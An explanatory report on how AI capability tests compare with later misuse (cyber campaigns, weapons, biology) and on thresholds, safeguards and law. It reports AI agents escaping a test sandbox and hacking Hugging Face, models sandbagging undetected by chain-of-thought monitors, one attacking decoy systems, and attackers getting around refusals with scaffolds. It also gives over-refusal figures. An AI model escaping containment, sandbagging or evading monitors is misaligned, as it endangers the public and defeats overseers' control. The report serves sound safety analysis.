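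However, the people in these experiments had agreed to take part and were paid for conversations that typically lasted 10 to 14 minutes. A fraudster or propagandist first has to get someone to reply. The experiments also matched strangers who communicated only by text, and the largest possible donation was £1. AI might do better or worse in a months-long romance scam, where trust builds gradually and the victim may ask for a video call.

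### A missing trial of attackers

In cybersecurity, controlled studies of people working with AI have looked at defence. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), non-experts got significantly better at tasks such as detecting intruders when they worked with a model. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) sets out a plan for testing how AI affects people who repair security flaws. The hypothesis is that they will work faster with AI but make less secure repairs, even though they will feel that it helped.

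Published trials that do the same for attackers are hard to find. This is a serious gap because a trial could settle whether AI lets unskilled people carry out attacks they could not manage before, which the case reports could not. Researchers could have beginners and experienced testers attack a simulated company network like AISI's, let half of each group use a model, and compare how far people got with and without the model. The difference among beginners would measure uplift for the unskilled, and comparing it with the difference among experienced testers would show which group gains more.

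This would also be easier to run safely than a biology trial, since the attack could stay inside an isolated network. But it might be less useful for the newest models, because Mythos Preview can sometimes take over such a network without human help. Researchers would then need harder networks, with active defenders, to find out whether a skilled person adds anything.

### Harmless substitutes, ordinary volunteers and old models

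Like tests of models alone, the laboratory trial had to use a safe substitute for the real task. Hong and colleagues chose a harmless virus and kept the tasks separate, so that nobody completed a whole project. They also provided the laboratory, equipment and materials, so the trial cannot show whether AI would help a real attacker obtain these. It also cannot show whether AI would help an attacker spread a pathogen.

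The volunteers were also unlike most people who would attempt such a crime. They earned an hourly wage, with a bonus for finishing the protocol, and were not allowed to study the tasks at home. A determined attacker could work for years, find skilled partners and pay for better tools. These advantages would raise the success rate with or without AI, so it is unclear whether they would make the uplift from AI larger or smaller.

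The ban on outside help may have exaggerated how much AI helped, because people without AI could not ask an online forum or email an expert. But asking other people is risky for someone planning an attack, so the ban may be more realistic than it seems.

The hardest problem to avoid is that results go out of date. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and GPT-5 became available to the participants only in the last few weeks, so most of their work relied on older models. By the time the paper came out in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had already been released, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months later. People's skill at using AI also changes. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

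A developer can run a two-day planning exercise before it releases a model, but an eight-week laboratory trial would often take too long. Researchers could occasionally run both on the same group of people to learn how well written plans predict success in the laboratory. They could then make better use of the quick exercises for each new model. Until then, a large effect in a planning exercise is a reason for concern, but researchers can't use it to calculate how many more people could make a virus.

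## Whether tests gave warning of the misuse that followed

One way to judge capability evaluations is to compare their dates with those of later misuse. A warning is useful if it comes early enough for someone to act and the test resembles the later misuse closely enough for people to see the danger.

Tests can seem in hindsight to have predicted misuse better than they did. Companies publish cases some time after discovering them, so comparing publication dates gives the tests too much credit. For example, Anthropic detected GTG-1002 in September 2025, but the public didn't learn of it until November. After an attack, people can also easily find one test among hundreds that resembled it and forget the warnings about harms that never occurred.

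| Kind of misuse | Relevant test | Misuse | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on whole networks | Toolkit research, January 2025 | Extortion campaign identified in June 2025, GTG-1002 detected in September 2025 | Test |
| Guidance software for weapons | Drone tests, September 2026 | Under way by May 2026 | Misuse |
| Research useful for biological weapons | Tests of Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Five projects, published in September 2026, with no proof of harmful intent | Test |

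### The toolkit research of 2025

In June 2025 Anthropic publicised research with Carnegie Mellon University on whether general-purpose models could attack an entire computer network. The paper, *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), had first appeared that January. It tested six models on ten simulated networks, most with 25 to 50 computers. One was modelled on the Equifax data breach, among the costliest cyberattacks in history.

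Without help, none of the models completed an attack, and only Claude Sonnet 3.5 stole even a single file. The researchers then gave the models Incalmo, a toolkit that translates a general plan of attack into the exact commands needed to execute it. With the toolkit, models took over five of the ten networks completely and four partly, and all six models had at least some success against the imitation of Equifax. The models could apparently already plan an attack but could not reliably execute it.

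The simulated networks had known flaws and no active defences. The researchers had also designed parts of the toolkit for these networks, so it would have needed more tools to threaten real networks.

People could take the result as either a warning or a reassurance. Campus Technology's *Research* (2025), published that August, reported that models were "still far from executing real-world cyber attacks" unless they had this kind of help. About five weeks later, Anthropic detected a group, GTG-1002, that had built such help for itself. Its scaffold connected Claude to ordinary penetration testing tools, and according to Anthropic, the group's custom work went into integration "rather than novel capabilities".

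The toolkit research therefore gave a fairly specific warning about the method, roughly eight months before Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 campaign, or three months counting from when Anthropic publicised the work. It gave less notice of the extortion campaign, which Anthropic identified in the same month as it publicised the toolkit. The research could not show how well the method would work against real organisations with defences. The resemblance does not mean that GTG-1002 copied the researchers. Anthropic does not claim that it did, and connecting a model to existing tools is a fairly obvious idea.

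### What the release tests said about the misused models

Anthropic has not said which Claude model GTG-1002 used. The strongest candidates at the time were Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, and Claude Opus 4.1, released in August.

In its system card (the safety report released with a model) for the May models, Anthropic described a threat model close to what happened, in which elite attackers might use AI to run many operations in parallel, "possibly assisted by an expert-distilled harness", meaning a scaffold with experts' know-how built in. Anthropic tested for this by running Opus 4 with Incalmo on three simulated networks, but reported only that it generally did better than an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Readers could not tell whether Opus 4 had taken over all three networks or none. Anthropic did not run this test on Sonnet 4.

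The company concluded that the two models "do not demonstrate catastrophically risky capabilities in the cyber domain". GTG-1002 did not disprove this, since a handful of intrusions is not a catastrophe. But few readers of that sentence would have expected that a spy agency could soon delegate most of its hands-on work to Claude. The company had tested for the ability to cause a disaster, and the misuse that followed was serious but much smaller. Anthropic's safety policy also set no formal threshold for cyber abilities, so no score would have required the company to act.

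Anthropic tested Opus 4.1 less because it considered the model only a small improvement. According to the *Claude 4.1 System Card*, the company ran a subset of its cyber tests and arranged no new testing by governments. The only cyber score it reported was 18 out of 35 challenges solved, compared with 16 for Opus 4.

Irregular, the outside security firm that tested both May models, reported in *From Scripts to Strategy* that Opus 4 solved 31 of 48 challenges and Sonnet 4 solved 25. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), which summarises the same work, says that Opus 4 had become much better at multi-step attacks but still struggled to keep to a long plan when it met unexpected obstacles.

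GTG-1002's scaffold made up for much of this weakness. It kept track of each attack, decided when to move to the next stage and combined results from several sessions, so Claude did not have to manage the whole plan itself. A weakness that testers find in a model may therefore not limit a user who can build software around the model.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out on 29 September 2025, about two weeks after Anthropic detected the campaign. CyberScoop reported that the company had also tested this model on simulated networks with Carnegie Mellon. Its system card nevertheless said that expert testers thought the model unable to conduct "mostly-autonomous or advanced cyber operations". This seems to conflict with Anthropic's claim, six weeks later, that an earlier Claude model had done 80 to 90% of the campaign's tactical work. Both statements can be true if the testers were judging what the model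 could do mostly by itself, without an elaborate scaffold and experienced operators. In that case, they did not assess the way attackers were using Claude.

Four days after releasing Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic said in *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) that AI had reached an "inflection point" in cybersecurity. By then it was relying on both tests and cases of misuse, including the extortion campaign and an espionage operation against telecommunications companies. When Anthropic described GTG-1002 in November, it said it had predicted that such abilities would develop, but that how quickly they had done so at scale stood out.

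Overall, the 2025 tests correctly indicated how attackers would use models but gave a poor idea of how soon. This was partly because of the tests themselves and partly because of how people reported them.

Tests gave a clearer warning in 2026. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Anthropic restricted access to the model and found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos models up to August 2026. Evaluators hope for this order of events, but nobody can tell how many attackers would have used the model if Anthropic had put it on general sale.

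### Weapons: the investigators got there first

Anthropic's investigators found people misusing Claude for conventional weapons work before the company had published any test of how well Claude could do it. Anthropic says it uses its drone simulations to show how quickly models are improving, not to argue that the threat is real, because its investigators had already found people successfully using models in this way. The investigators' discoveries also led to the new classifiers that block weapons work.

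The delay probably reflects what people were most worried about. Anthropic notes that cybersecurity and biology are among the best-studied areas of AI misuse, even though most modern conflict involves neither. Evaluators had concentrated on harms that could kill tens of thousands of people at once, which excluded guided rockets. This was a reasonable use of limited time, but it left out a kind of misuse that was already practical.

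An earlier test might well have given warning. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model that hit the parked car on only 5% of launches, did much better at dropping a simulated payload from a drone. On 92% of its flights against a stationary target, the typical drop landed within five metres, roughly the lethal radius of a grenade. If a model this weak can do the easiest version of the task, some older models might have done it too, but this is a guess because the published results cover only recent models.

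The tests can still give warning of what comes next. In one, satellite navigation failed during the final approach, and the best models detected the failure and steered using other sensors. Opus 5 typically ended up 15 to 20 metres from the destination, while Kimi K3, the open-weight model, ended up more than 100 metres away. No model succeeded in the hardest setting, in which a false signal gradually pulled the drone off course. If a later model does, the people who defend against drones will know that false signals, one of their cheaper methods, are becoming less effective.

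### Fraud, propaganda and sexual imagery: abilities that were already obvious

It was obvious without testing that a model able to translate and write friendly messages could help run a romance scam. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues had already predicted cheaper, better-targeted deception. It was also obvious that models could help produce propaganda and alter photographs. In the Grok case, the useful test would have been to ask the system to undress a person in a photograph and see whether its safeguards prevented it.

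Capability evaluations could still help where a fraud depends on a task that models do badly. The studio with 20 dating apps still needed real people because Claude could not appear on live video calls. A test that tracked how convincingly AI systems can hold such a call would show when similar businesses could do without real people.

### Biology: a warning that nobody can check

Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 under stronger safeguards, which it calls the ASL-3 Standard. According to a summary of the biology chapter of the model's *System card*, Anthropic's tests could not rule out that Opus 4 would substantially help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Anthropic released the weaker Sonnet 4 under its less strict ASL-2 Standard. It made both decisions about 16 months before publishing its five cases of biological misuse.

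One of those cases fits how the tests had ranked the models. The bird flu researcher used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and the tests and safeguards seem to have steered them towards these models, which could help them less. However, Anthropic made all of these judgements itself.

The tests did not predict the cases. A test can show that a model would help somebody who wanted to build a biological weapon, but it cannot show that any such person exists or would turn to a model, and the five cases do not show this either.

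The lack of known attacks doesn't show that the warning was wrong. The safeguards may have stopped somebody, in which case there would be no attack to show that they were needed. Or nobody may have tried, or the models may have been less useful than the tests suggested.

### What experts expected

Because there are no attacks to count, researchers have asked experts how much a test result should change estimates of the risk. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. They asked for estimates of the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

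The median expert put the annual risk of such an epidemic at 0.3%. When the researchers asked what the risk would be if AI could match the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the median rose to 1.5%. If the annual risk held steady for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the lower figure (1 − 0.997^10) and 14% at the higher one (1 − 0.985^10).

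Someone who imagines AI matching the virologists by early 2026 will also suppose that progress is fast and that the models of 2028 will be far better. The estimate probably includes some of that expectation, so it does not mean that passing the test would itself make an epidemic five times as likely.

Most of the participants, who knew the subject well, thought that AI would not reach this level until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, reports in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

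A later survey found a mistake in the opposite direction. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the outcome of the laboratory trial with 153 novices.

| Share of novices completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
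|---|---|---|
| Median prediction, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median prediction, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median prediction, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' predictions were furthest from the actual result, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, though there were only 17 virologists. AI did well on virology questions far sooner than experts expected, but they then overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory. A high score on a written test seems to be a weaker sign of danger than people first assumed.

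In the later survey, the median forecast of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, even though o3 had by then met the condition under which the earlier experts had forecast 1.5%. The later question also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage, which should have raised the estimate. The comparison is rough because different people took part, but few of the later respondents seem to have treated the virology score as a reason to raise their estimate fivefold.

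Among the 65 people who answered again after learning the result of the trial, the median estimate of the risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. But they put the risk at 0.7% when asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%.

All of these figures are estimates. In the first round of the later survey, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. That survey also counted accidental leaks from laboratories, so misuse accounts for only part of its median estimate.

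In the 2025 survey, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make the influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if the leading models were required to be closed and better protected against people who try to get around safeguards, and if screening of DNA orders was compulsory. But safeguards on closed models lose much of their value once somebody publishes an open-weight model that can do the same things.

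### How much time a test buys

The gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones therefore roughly limits lead time. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind. In July, AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks.

Suppose evaluators find a dangerous ability one month before a closed model's release, and the developer publishes the result on release day. If an open-weight model gains the same ability four to seven months after that, the developer has five to eight months to prepare and everyone else has four to seven. A hospital that needs three months to pay for and install better security would finish with one to four months to spare. If the developer waited two months after release to publish, the hospital might finish anywhere from two months early to one month late.

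Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so AISI's range implies that a comparable open-weight model would appear between August and November of that year. Dario Amodei expected a longer gap. Axios' *New AI tools speed up known hacking tactics, early testers say* (2026) reported that he expected open-source and Chinese developers to reproduce the model's cyber abilities within 6 to 12 months, or between October 2026 and April 2027.

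Tests give less lead time when they reveal an ability late, which can happen if evaluators make too few attempts. Anthropic had Sonnet 4.5 look for unknown flaws in real open-source programs. It found new flaws in 5% of the programs with one attempt at each, and in more than 33% with 30 attempts. Thirty attempts at a related task cost about $45. Anthropic saw impressive results from repeated attempts even with models several generations older. In such cases, many people already have access to models with the ability by the time evaluators notice it.

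A better scaffold has the same effect. Someone could add a toolkit like Incalmo to an open-weight model that has been available for a year, and evaluators who had tested the model without such a scaffold would have given no warning.

The gap also gives no protection against misuse of the closed model. GTG-1002 did not have to wait for an open-weight model, because Claude was already on sale and the group got around its safeguards. The gap delays misuse by four to seven months only if the developer's safeguards or access limits hold for that long.

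Defenders have more time than the gap suggests, because an attacker who can download a model still has to learn to use it and pay to run it. According to Axios, AISI used up to 100 million tokens in some of its tests, and security staff at Cisco found that the new models worked best with experienced testers and a good scaffold.

The best closed models also keep improving while open-weight models catch up. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks the leading models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, if open-weight models take 4 to 7 months to reach the closed models' old level, the leading models can by then handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long (2^(4/4.7) and 2^(7/4.7)). Defenders can use that advantage if developers give them access and the safeguards do not misclassify their work as an attack.

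Whether a few months are enough depends on the harm. A software company can fix many flaws in that time. Developing a vaccine can take years, so a test would have to reveal a dangerous biological ability much earlier to be as useful. For the simplest weapons work, there is no lead time left. Kimi K3, which anyone can download, scored 83% on the same payload test in which Sonnet 5 scored 92%. It is well behind the best models on harder targets, but Anthropic warns that the gap "should not be mistaken for safety".

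### How reports and tests correct each other

Misuse reports show which abilities people want. Anthropic built its attack-drone tests around tasks like those its investigators had seen, and without those cases it might have put the effort into more virology questions. Reports also show what software to give a model in a test. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, and that free programs such as PentAGI reproduce much of the group's scaffold. Evaluators who test a model without a scaffold are now testing a setup that few serious attackers would use.

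Tests, in turn, correct the impression that reports give of future misuse. In Anthropic's cases from 2026, attackers generally used familiar techniques and did not need the strongest models. The results for Mythos Preview suggest that this may change once models of that strength are cheap and easy to get. Reports may miss the change if attackers move to open-weight models, because providers can report only the misuse they can see.

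Developers could learn more by comparing their tests with the misuse that followed after a serious case. Anthropic could repeat its 2025 tests on the version of Claude that GTG-1002 used, with a scaffold like the group's. If the model did much better than it had at release, the original tests were too weak, and if it did about the same, people had the evidence in May and misjudged it. Developers could also write down, with each new model, what misuse they expect within a year and how likely they think it is. Outsiders could then count the false alarms as well as the warnings that came true.

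## How test results lead to safeguards and limits on access

For test results to lead to restrictions, the developer has to decide in advance what level of ability it will treat as dangerous, judge whether a new model has reached that level, and choose which users get which abilities. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each made such a decision about a major model and published much of their reasoning.

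### Capability thresholds

OpenAI sets its thresholds in a policy called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic in its Responsible Scaling Policy. "CB" in Anthropic's labels stands for chemical and biological.

| Threshold | What a model at this level can do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High in biology and chemistry | Give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats |
| OpenAI, Critical in biology and chemistry | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the engineering without people |
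| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity | Write working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions |
| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity | Do this without human help for many hardened critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
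| Anthropic, CB-2 | Stand in for world-leading specialists in developing novel weapons |

Nobody can safely check most of these definitions directly, so developers use substitute tests, each with a pass mark. For the High threshold in biology, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra four tests of laboratory troubleshooting, and the model passed three. It scored 56% on the Virology Capabilities Test, where the pass mark was 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

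The result of another test depended on how OpenAI treated refusals. Astra answered 38 of 60 questions correctly (63%), below the mark of 80%, and refused or sidestepped 16. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, which raised the score to 90%. Without that rule, Astra would have needed to answer at least 10 of those 16 correctly to reach 80%.

Counting refusals this way follows from a broader precautionary rule, under which a developer acts when it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. The rule makes sense because test scores are lower bounds on what a model can do, and because a mistaken release could do far more damage than a mistaken restriction. Anthropic applied the rule to Claude Opus 4 in 2025, as the model's *System card* explains. OpenAI went further in *Strengthening cyber resilience*, saying it was planning as though every new model could reach the High level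 in cybersecurity.

The rule becomes less informative as models improve, because eventually no test can rule anything out. OpenAI suspects that two of the three biology tests Astra passed have become too easy, and is considering retiring them. It also says that laboratory trials might later change its conclusion, which is a real possibility given the results of the trial with 153 novices.

### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

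On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, including isolated test environments, limited network access and stronger protection of the model's weights. Automatic monitors also began reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and could alert security staff.

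OpenAI applied the threshold to its own use of the model because someone could steal the weights, or the model itself could attack another system during training. OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face in July, and the company had paused some training for two weeks afterwards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the break-in and the early results on Astra as reasons for stronger safeguards throughout training.

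OpenAI then tested Astra on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI thought the model might have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and attacked through a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered two unreported flaws.

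OpenAI's security experts also tested Astra on a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised it for safety but gave it no hints. Astra broke out of the browser's protective sandbox after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the public version's defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to break the public version. Starting from an ordinary user account, it gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

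On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. Someone could dispute this on the published evidence, because the definition refers to "many" hardened systems and OpenAI's experts described success against two. Irregular, an outside security firm, found that Astra solved 86 of its 226 hardest-to-fake challenges, which use real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used that result to argue for the lower level, but it chose the level that required more precautions.

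OpenAI released Astra on 3 September despite its Critical rating. The company's framework allows this once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Daybreak Blue, a vetted programme for defenders, was to follow.

### Claude Opus 5.5: known weapons but not novel ones

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Its *System card* treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic placed Opus 5.5 below CB-2 mainly because it differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company had already judged to be below CB-2, and had several of the same disqualifying weaknesses. Anthropic thinks these weaknesses limit how far the model can replace scarce human experts.

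The comparison saves time, but it also carries over any mistake in the earlier judgement. Anthropic had been less certain about Mythos 5, an earlier model in the same series. In *Claude Fable 5*, published in June 2026, Anthropic called its decision that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that the model could significantly help well-resourced threat actors if it had no safeguards. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, points out that the decision depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work. Such evaluations are hard for outsiders to repeat.

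Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 5.5 did not depend only on whether the model reached a risk threshold. Anthropic gave it the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5, even though it judged the model below CB-2. It also restricted cyber tasks, although cyberattacks are not among the four categories of catastrophic risk in its policy.

### Filters, monitoring and vetted users

Astra has layered safeguards. The first is the model's training, which led it to refuse 91.5% of requests in cyber tests designed to get around refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, a user who tried ten times would still have a 59% chance of getting past this layer at least once (1 − 0.915^10), which is why OpenAI does not rely on it alone.

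Automatic filters are the next safeguard. A fast classifier identifies conversations about biology or hacking and passes suspicious ones to a slower model, which determines whether to block the answer. For higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors Astra's internal activity while it writes. If that activity suggests harmful content, the system stops sending text to the user until a second check is complete. OpenAI also restricts accounts it considers risky to a version of the model that refuses most dual-use cyber requests.

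Monitoring can also fail. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls what it writes in its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. When testers told Astra to deliberately underperform in evaluations, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI found this under adversarial instructions, not in ordinary use, but it also makes a low test score less reassuring.

Anthropic sells one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have different levels of safeguards, according to its *System card*. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that for Opus 5.5, Anthropic sends most cybersecurity tasks to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so customers still get an answer, but from a less capable model.

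Some developers give vetted users more access. Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program for security professionals and a Life Sciences Verification Program for organisations whose research the filters obstruct. OpenAI has similar schemes, including Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 92% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit (a small attack program that shows a flaw is real) with Daybreak Blue, compared with 2.4% under normal safeguards. Vetting did not remove all limits, since Astra with Daybreak Blue fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of arbitrary cyber requests.

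Developers can also give defenders access to a model before its general release. Under Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, organisations responsible for widely used software got Claude Mythos Preview first so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

Vetted accounts are also more valuable to steal. OpenAI plans for the possibility that trusted identities will be compromised, and hackers have already used stolen API keys. Vetting therefore has to continue after a user joins, and OpenAI keeps monitoring people in its programmes.

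### The cost to legitimate researchers

In August 2026 Anthropic changed Fable 5 to block about 85% fewer biology requests, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). It wanted to reduce false alarms, but continued to bar dual-use virology and toxicology. If most of the blocks it removed were mistakes, then most of the blocks biologists had encountered were mistakes too.

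In *Claude Opus 5*, the AI blogger thezvi questioned whether Fable's biology filters needed to be so strict. Opus 5 did slightly better than Mythos 5 on virology but had looser filters. Anthropic justified this by citing Opus 5's other limitations, such as making its work needlessly complicated. Those limitations are poor grounds for a large difference in access if a user can correct them with better instructions.

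On OpenAI's biology test prompts, Astra wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless requests, up from 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but unsafe responses to the most severe requests fell from 5.7% to 0.2%. The prompts were specially chosen, so these rates do not measure how many real researchers lost work. OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards could interrupt tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A ChatGPT user may be able to review a flagged action and continue, but a task running through the API stops.

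The companies reply that the friction is partly temporary and that researchers can apply for wider access. Anthropic said it chose a "temporarily wider safety margin" for Opus 5.5's cyber filters while it worked on false alarms. This answer is reasonable for a pharmaceutical company or a large security firm, but less helpful to an independent biologist, because both companies' biology programmes are for organisations. Defenders may also need help within hours, as Hugging Face did when closed models refused to help it investigate the July attack. Programmes that verify people before an emergency would help, as long as small organisations can join.

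### What the law requires

European law comes closest to directly requiring developers to test their models, which is different from requiring them to publish the results or let an outsider audit them. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to evaluate it, including by adversarial testing. The developer must also assess and reduce the risks, secure the model, and report serious incidents to the authorities. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later.

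Most of the resulting documents go to regulators, so the public may see little of them. The Act does not require routine outside audits, but the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. An accompanying voluntary code of practice calls for outside evaluation in many cases.

California relies more on publication. In 2024 its governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety and testing obligations on developers of large models. SB 53, which passed in 2025, became the first US law regulating frontier developers, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, follow that framework, and summarise their assessments when they release a new model.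 They must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any.

SB 53 makes the promises in a company's own framework legally binding but sets no minimum for most of them, so a company that promises less has fewer legal duties. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Its main duties apply from 1 January 2027.

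| | Duty to test | Duty to publish | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for models with systemic risk | Limited | Not routine, but the AI Office can evaluate models |
| California SB 53 | As the developer's own framework provides | Yes | Not required |

### Developers grade themselves and can change the rules

In both September decisions, the company that stood to profit from the model also wrote the threshold, chose the tests and decided whether the model had passed. OpenAI also sets provisional pass marks for new tests. One test asks a model to predict how well the spike proteins of three bat coronaviruses let a virus enter cells. OpenAI set the pass mark at 0.75 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored far lower, at most 0.45, but outsiders have no independent standard for judging whether 0.75 is the right mark.

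Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026. According to notes by hugobowne, in *Section 2*, the policy moved from yes-or-no thresholds towards overall judgements of risk, with regular reports covering all of the company's models. The first of these, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel ones low, with substantial uncertainty. Semafor reported that the new policy also dropped a pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

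The company later changed CB-2 as well. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold used to cover models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert support. A model now has to be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the blogger thezvi objects in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the new threshold is strictly harder to meet and assumes that a shortage of top specialists is the only obstacle that matters.

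He is right that the new threshold is harder to meet, and this may have affected a decision. Weeks after the change, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. Under the old wording, that might have met the threshold, depending on whether the help extended to novel weapons.

Companies have good reasons to revise thresholds. Early definitions were vague, and many tests no longer distinguish between strong models. A threshold that names a specific obstacle is easier to test than one about general "help". Reports on overall risk can also account for safeguards, which a capability threshold doesn't cover. But a company could make honest revisions more convincing by judging at least one new model under both the old and new wording and publishing both results.

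Outside evaluators can find errors that a developer missed or preferred not to look for. Irregular and SecureBio tested Astra before release, and METR and Frontier Design tested Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). But outside evaluators depend on the developer for access, and they do not decide what happens next. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide, using a safeguards report that the public sees only in summary. Rather than test the model again, an auditor with access to the full report could check whether the company had followed its own rules.

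### When the test causes the harm

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure its models' ability to turn known flaws into working attacks. No malicious user was involved, but the models escaped from an environment that was supposed to be isolated, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to a later complaint by the state of California.

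OpenAI believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. Capability evaluations generally run without some of these safeguards, because testers switch off refusals and filters. In a hacking test, this removes protections just when the model is working hardest to break into a system, so the test environment must be secure enough to contain the model without them.

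OpenAI now uses a fully offline version of ExploitGym. It also built decoy targets to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems when a task was too hard. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests without production safeguards, and Astra never did. The company later cautioned that observing no failures does not prove a model is reliable in other settings. A model tested without internet access may also do worse than it would for a real attacker.

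If developers gave up such tests, they would discover the same abilities only after release, when far more people could use them. The better response to the criticism is to treat a dangerous evaluation like other hazardous laboratory work and run it only once containment is ready. California argues that OpenAI did not meet this standard.

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he also accuses OpenAI of ignoring or missing earlier signs of agents escaping.

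Bonta called the attack one of "80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that OpenAI itself had reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a company spokesperson replies that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. A Claude model reportedly broke into a real company during a security test as well, which gives this reply some support. But a problem can still result from negligence even if other laboratories share it.

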